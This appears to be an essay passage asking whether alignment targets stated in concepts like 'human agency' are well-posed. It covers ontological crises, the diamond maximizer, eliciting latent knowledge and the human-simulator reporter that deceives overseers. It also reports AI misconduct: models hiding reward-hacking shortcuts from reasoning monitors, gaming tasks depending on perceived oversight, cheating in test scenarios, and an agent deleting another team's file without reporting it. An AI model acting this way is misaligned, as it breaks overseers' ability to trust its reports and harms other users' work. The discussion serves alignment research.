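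Almost all the mathematically possible questions about a gas concern the arrangement of particular molecules, and temperature does little to answer them. To explain why temperature is special, the realist therefore has to mention observers who can't keep track of individual molecules, even if that class of observers is very wide.

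## Is an alignment target stated in high-level variables well-posed?

An alignment target is a statement of what people want an AI system to bring about or respect. Nobody could write one in terms of microstates, so developers use high-level terms. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The Spec now rests on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes:

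- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimization:** respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences.
- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
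- **Care:** attending to the circumstances of those affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work.

Each value sorts detailed situations into better and worse ones, so each is a coarse-graining. OpenAI has also sorted these situations differently. Its *Model Spec* (2025) opened with the aims of empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concentrates on the differences between the new text and the version it replaced, but finds the two similar in philosophy and practice.

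Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes only slightly when the problem does. We can apply similar conditions to an alignment target such as "respect human agency". The AI's model of the world has to contain a variable for human agency, or enough information to compute it. Only one variable should fit the target as written. And that variable should remain a good guide when the model or the situation changes.

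### When the model of the world changes

An alignment target can lose its meaning when an AI changes its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not include atoms. The region is just as warm as before, but the agent can no longer tell whether it has met its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

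His remedy is a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. Each new state gets the value U that the programmers gave the old state it maps to. Where the match is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each candidate old state, and the new state gets the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹, and asks that each model be able to do the other's work. For every action, he wants

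φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁,

where T₀ and T₁ are the old and new transition matrices for that action. Reading from right to left, the agent translates its new state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

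De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the five-square corridor with the same end of the four-square one, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

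The goal in this example is easy to translate because the agent's sensors uniquely identify it. If the goal had been the second square, the same map would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The original goal doesn't specify whether standing in the middle is half a success.

Some goals would have no unique translation. Suppose the sensor reported only "end" or "not an end", and the agent's only action was to step in a random direction. The mirror image of any map would predict everything equally well, but it would give the right end's value to the left end. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, so his method couldn't use the word "right" to choose between them.

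De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's own sensor readings, which remain defined however the agent's theory changes. He rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for the changes the builders want, and an agent might manipulate the readings.

### Where are the diamonds?

To test whether the trouble comes from vague goals, Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chooses a goal that looks perfectly precise. The problem is to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had practically unlimited computing power. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

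Even with this goal, we may be wrong about what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. If we are right, we may still be unable to find them in the agent's model, which might be any computer program that correctly predicts what the agent's camera will show. There is no general rule for extracting a diamond count from an arbitrary program.

Programmers could close the second gap by letting the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms, each labeled with its element. Counting diamonds would then be easy in every universe the agent can consider, but the real universe isn't one of them. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation open to it is that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation, and it is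 hard to say what it would do in ours.

According to Arbital, similar trouble is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic system would reason about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It could at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamond, and its goal would then have to be expressed in terms of the new representation.

A better model can also raise questions that the old goal left open. An agent that learns about neutrons will find that carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The agent could know every physical fact about carbon-14 and still not know whether it should count toward the goal, much as the chemists in Jaynes's story could not tell from the atoms alone how many kinds of argon to recognize. Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are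 persons. Learning more about their brains helps, but someone still has to decide how much the differences matter.

### Pointing at what people mean

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes the difficulty in terms of human values. People care about things they can't observe, such as whether a stranger is happy, and they want the stranger to be happy, not just to seem happy. But "stranger" and "happy" are variables in a person's model of the world, and some variables in such models correspond to nothing in the world itself. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do.

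Wentworth argues that an AI that adopts the human's model will share the human's mistakes and predict badly, but if it uses a better model, the variables the human cares about may not exist in that model. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve this. A picture may not show that a genocide is taking place, so an AI that learns from the rankings might conclude that people mind mass graves only when the graves appear in the news.

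He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. An alien with a very different model would notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees, so "tree" probably has a counterpart in the alien's model. But we lack a general way to say which variable in one model corresponds to a given variable in another.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn this into a problem about training. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault with cameras and machinery. It predicts what the cameras will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and make the cameras show a picture of it. To catch these, the developers train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases that people can judge with confidence.

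Two different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, looks up where the diamond is in the AI's model and puts the answer in human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers match whenever the person is right but differ when the person cannot detect the tampering. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training will favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

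Developers could try to reward some property that only the direct translator has. One suggestion was to favor reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the AI's model. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find plausible, so its answers vary without being more honest.

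*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a translation more exactly. It describes each course of events by two lists of features, one for the human's ontology and one for the AI's. A linear ontology translation computes each of the human's features as a weighted sum of the AI's features, using the same weights for every course of events. If two courses of events have the same AI features but different human features, no translation exists.

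The vault shows why a translation may also fail to be unique. Let v be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, and let c be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the AI tracks both, and the human feature is "the diamond is safe". If v and c agree in every training case, then

a × v + (1 − a) × c

fits the data perfectly for any number a. After tampering, v is 0 and c is 1, so the formula gives 1 − a. The direct translator has a = 1 and reports 0. The human simulator has a = 0 and reports that all is well. One labeled case of tampering would settle the matter in this tiny model, but there are many ways to fool a real camera, and people can label only the ones they detect.

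"Human agency" could have the same defect. The Spec mentions understanding, choosing and acting, which often improve together. But an assistant that offers a saver 200 pension plans instead of five widens the choice and makes it harder to understand. If a model were trained only on cases where all three improved, its training data would provide no basis for rating this change as good or bad.

Today's language models are much better placed than the diamond maximizer because they learned from vast amounts of text in which people use words such as "harm" and "honest". They very probably have some version of these concepts, though the boundaries may differ from those people intend.

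### What optimization does to an average

Suppose the concept exists and is unique, and everyone agrees which situations it covers. It can still be a bad target. Imagine a macrostate called "good" that contains 1,000 microstates, of which 999 are worth 1 and the last is worth −500. If each is equally likely, the average value is

(999 × 1 − 500) / 1,000 = 0.499.

Someone who sampled a few hundred of these microstates would probably see only ones worth 1 and approve the label.

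Suppose an AI system brings about "good" by drawing some possibilities at random and picking the one that is easiest to achieve. Suppose also that the bad microstate happens to be the easiest of all.

| Possibilities drawn | Chance of the bad microstate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.2% | about 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | −4.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −46.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −315.8 |
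| Every microstate | 100% | −500 |

Comparing just two possibilities is enough to wipe out the benefit. The label reads "good" in every row, and no microstate has changed in value. What changes is the intervention distribution, P. The average is

Σ P(i | do(good)) × v(i),

where v(i) is the value of microstate i. Optimization alters P, just as a change of diet altered what a given total cholesterol meant for the heart. A developer who measures the average under one distribution has learned little about the average under another.

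More optimization can also help. If the bad microstate took the most effort to reach, the system would pick it only if every draw produced it. With two draws, that would happen one time in a million, and the average would rise to almost 1. So the result depends on whether the easier ways of satisfying the label tend to be bad. For the vault they may well be, since tampering with a camera could be easier than stopping a skilled thief.

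A change in P can move the average by at most the difference in value between the best and worst microstates in the group, which here is 501. If every microstate in "good" were worth between 0.9 and 1, the average could not fall below 0.9, whichever microstates the system selected.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has reported a case in which training pressure separated a label from what people wanted it to indicate. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. Models sometimes take shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts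 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26 percent more common. We can combine these figures if we assume that the shortcuts themselves increased by the same percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 attempts involved a shortcut at the start.

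| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 900 | 874 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Attempts with clean-looking reasoning | 911 | 920 |
| Share of those that hide a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The macrostate "the reasoning mentions no shortcut" grew slightly, so a developer tracking only that label would have seen a small improvement. But within it, hidden shortcuts became about four times as common.

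This was one small run, and Google did not use a production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, but we can't tell from it whether the penalty also made shortcuts more common.

Other recent work suggests that how a model satisfies a target depends on its situation. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that training with an imperfect monitor can reward violations that the monitor misses.

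The problem is much worse in some models than in others. The AI safety company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating, at least in situations that someone has thought to test.

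### Does a target need a privileged abstraction?

Some people hope that targets will be safe if they use natural abstractions. The best argument for this comes from the theorems on natural latents. If a human concept is a natural latent and the theorems' other assumptions hold, the AI has enough information to recover it, and no essentially different concept meets the same conditions. This would settle both existence and uniqueness without anyone having to inspect the AI's model.

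But a natural concept can include things of very different value. Carbon is about as natural as any category in chemistry, yet a ring with a stone of pure carbon-14 would be dangerously radioactive and still count as a diamond ring by the definition above. The theorems concern what a variable predicts, so they can't guarantee that everything it covers is equally good. It is also an open question whether "human agency" is natural in this sense.

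A different view is that the target needs no privileged abstraction, because the AI only has to use the same one as the people who set the target. An AI can learn the concept of a counterfeit banknote from us and respect it, even though we wouldn't expect aliens to have that concept. The world doesn't determine which purpose an abstraction should serve, but the people who set the target have already chosen one. *ELK contest submission* proposes making the AI predict the world through human concepts, so that it couldn't form a plan in terms that people don't share.

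That proposal has the drawback Wentworth identified, that an AI confined to human concepts will predict badly wherever those concepts are wrong. The phrase "the one its authors use" is also a problem, because the human simulator follows its authors' judgments exactly, including those they would make if a fake video fooled them. Authors also may not have decided where a concept's boundary lies. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so these examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

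If an AI learned our concepts from a limited set of factual questions and then applied them correctly everywhere, it would know things about our values that were not in the data. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where that information could come from. One reply in the discussion is that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists, but that assumption is in doubt for carbon-14 and chimpanzees.

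Others therefore argue that targets should stay open to correction, because people discover that a category is too broad only when they meet a case they hadn't foreseen, and they then need to be able to divide it. OpenAI has adopted part of this view. Its new Model Spec asks models to cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models are to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

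Arbital raises the objection that "the programmers" is a high-level variable too. An AI that can no longer identify carbon atoms may not be able to identify programmers either. "Correction" is just as unclear, since an AI could accept every correction while shaping what its overseers see. Correction also comes too late if the AI's first mistake produces the microstate worth −500.

It is still the most defensible of these views for now. Whether a system stopped when someone told it to is much easier to check than whether it respected human agency, so less of the target has to be right from the start. But people can correct a target only if it already means something, and they have to rely on their own concepts to give it meaning, whether or not those concepts are natural.

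### When such a target is well-posed

The conditions for a well-posed target concern the situations that the system can actually bring about:

- If two of those situations differ in the target variable, the AI's model distinguishes them.
- Every translation of the variable that fits the evidence gives the same answer in all of them.
- Within each macrostate, their value is roughly constant.

"Roughly" means that differences within a macrostate are small compared with the gap between macrostates. If everything in "good" is worth between 0.8 and 1 and everything else is worth less than 0, no way of selecting microstates can make "good" the worse choice. People who only want to avoid disaster need only a guarantee that nothing in "good" is terrible, even if some of it is better than they expected.

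In the example with 1,000 microstates, giving the bad one its own label would meet the last condition perfectly, but someone would first have to know about it. The other way to meet the condition is to make the bad microstate unreachable. A system that can produce only the 999 others has a well-posed target. If it later gets a tool that can produce the bad one, the target becomes ill-posed even though its wording is the same. The same statement of values can therefore be adequate for a chatbot that answers cooking questions but inadequate for an agent that manages a company's computers.

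One of Gray Swan's tests shows why an agent's reach matters. According to Faisal, an agent was told to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This freed the space, as the instruction required. The developers could have written a more careful instruction or denied the agent permission to delete other teams' files.
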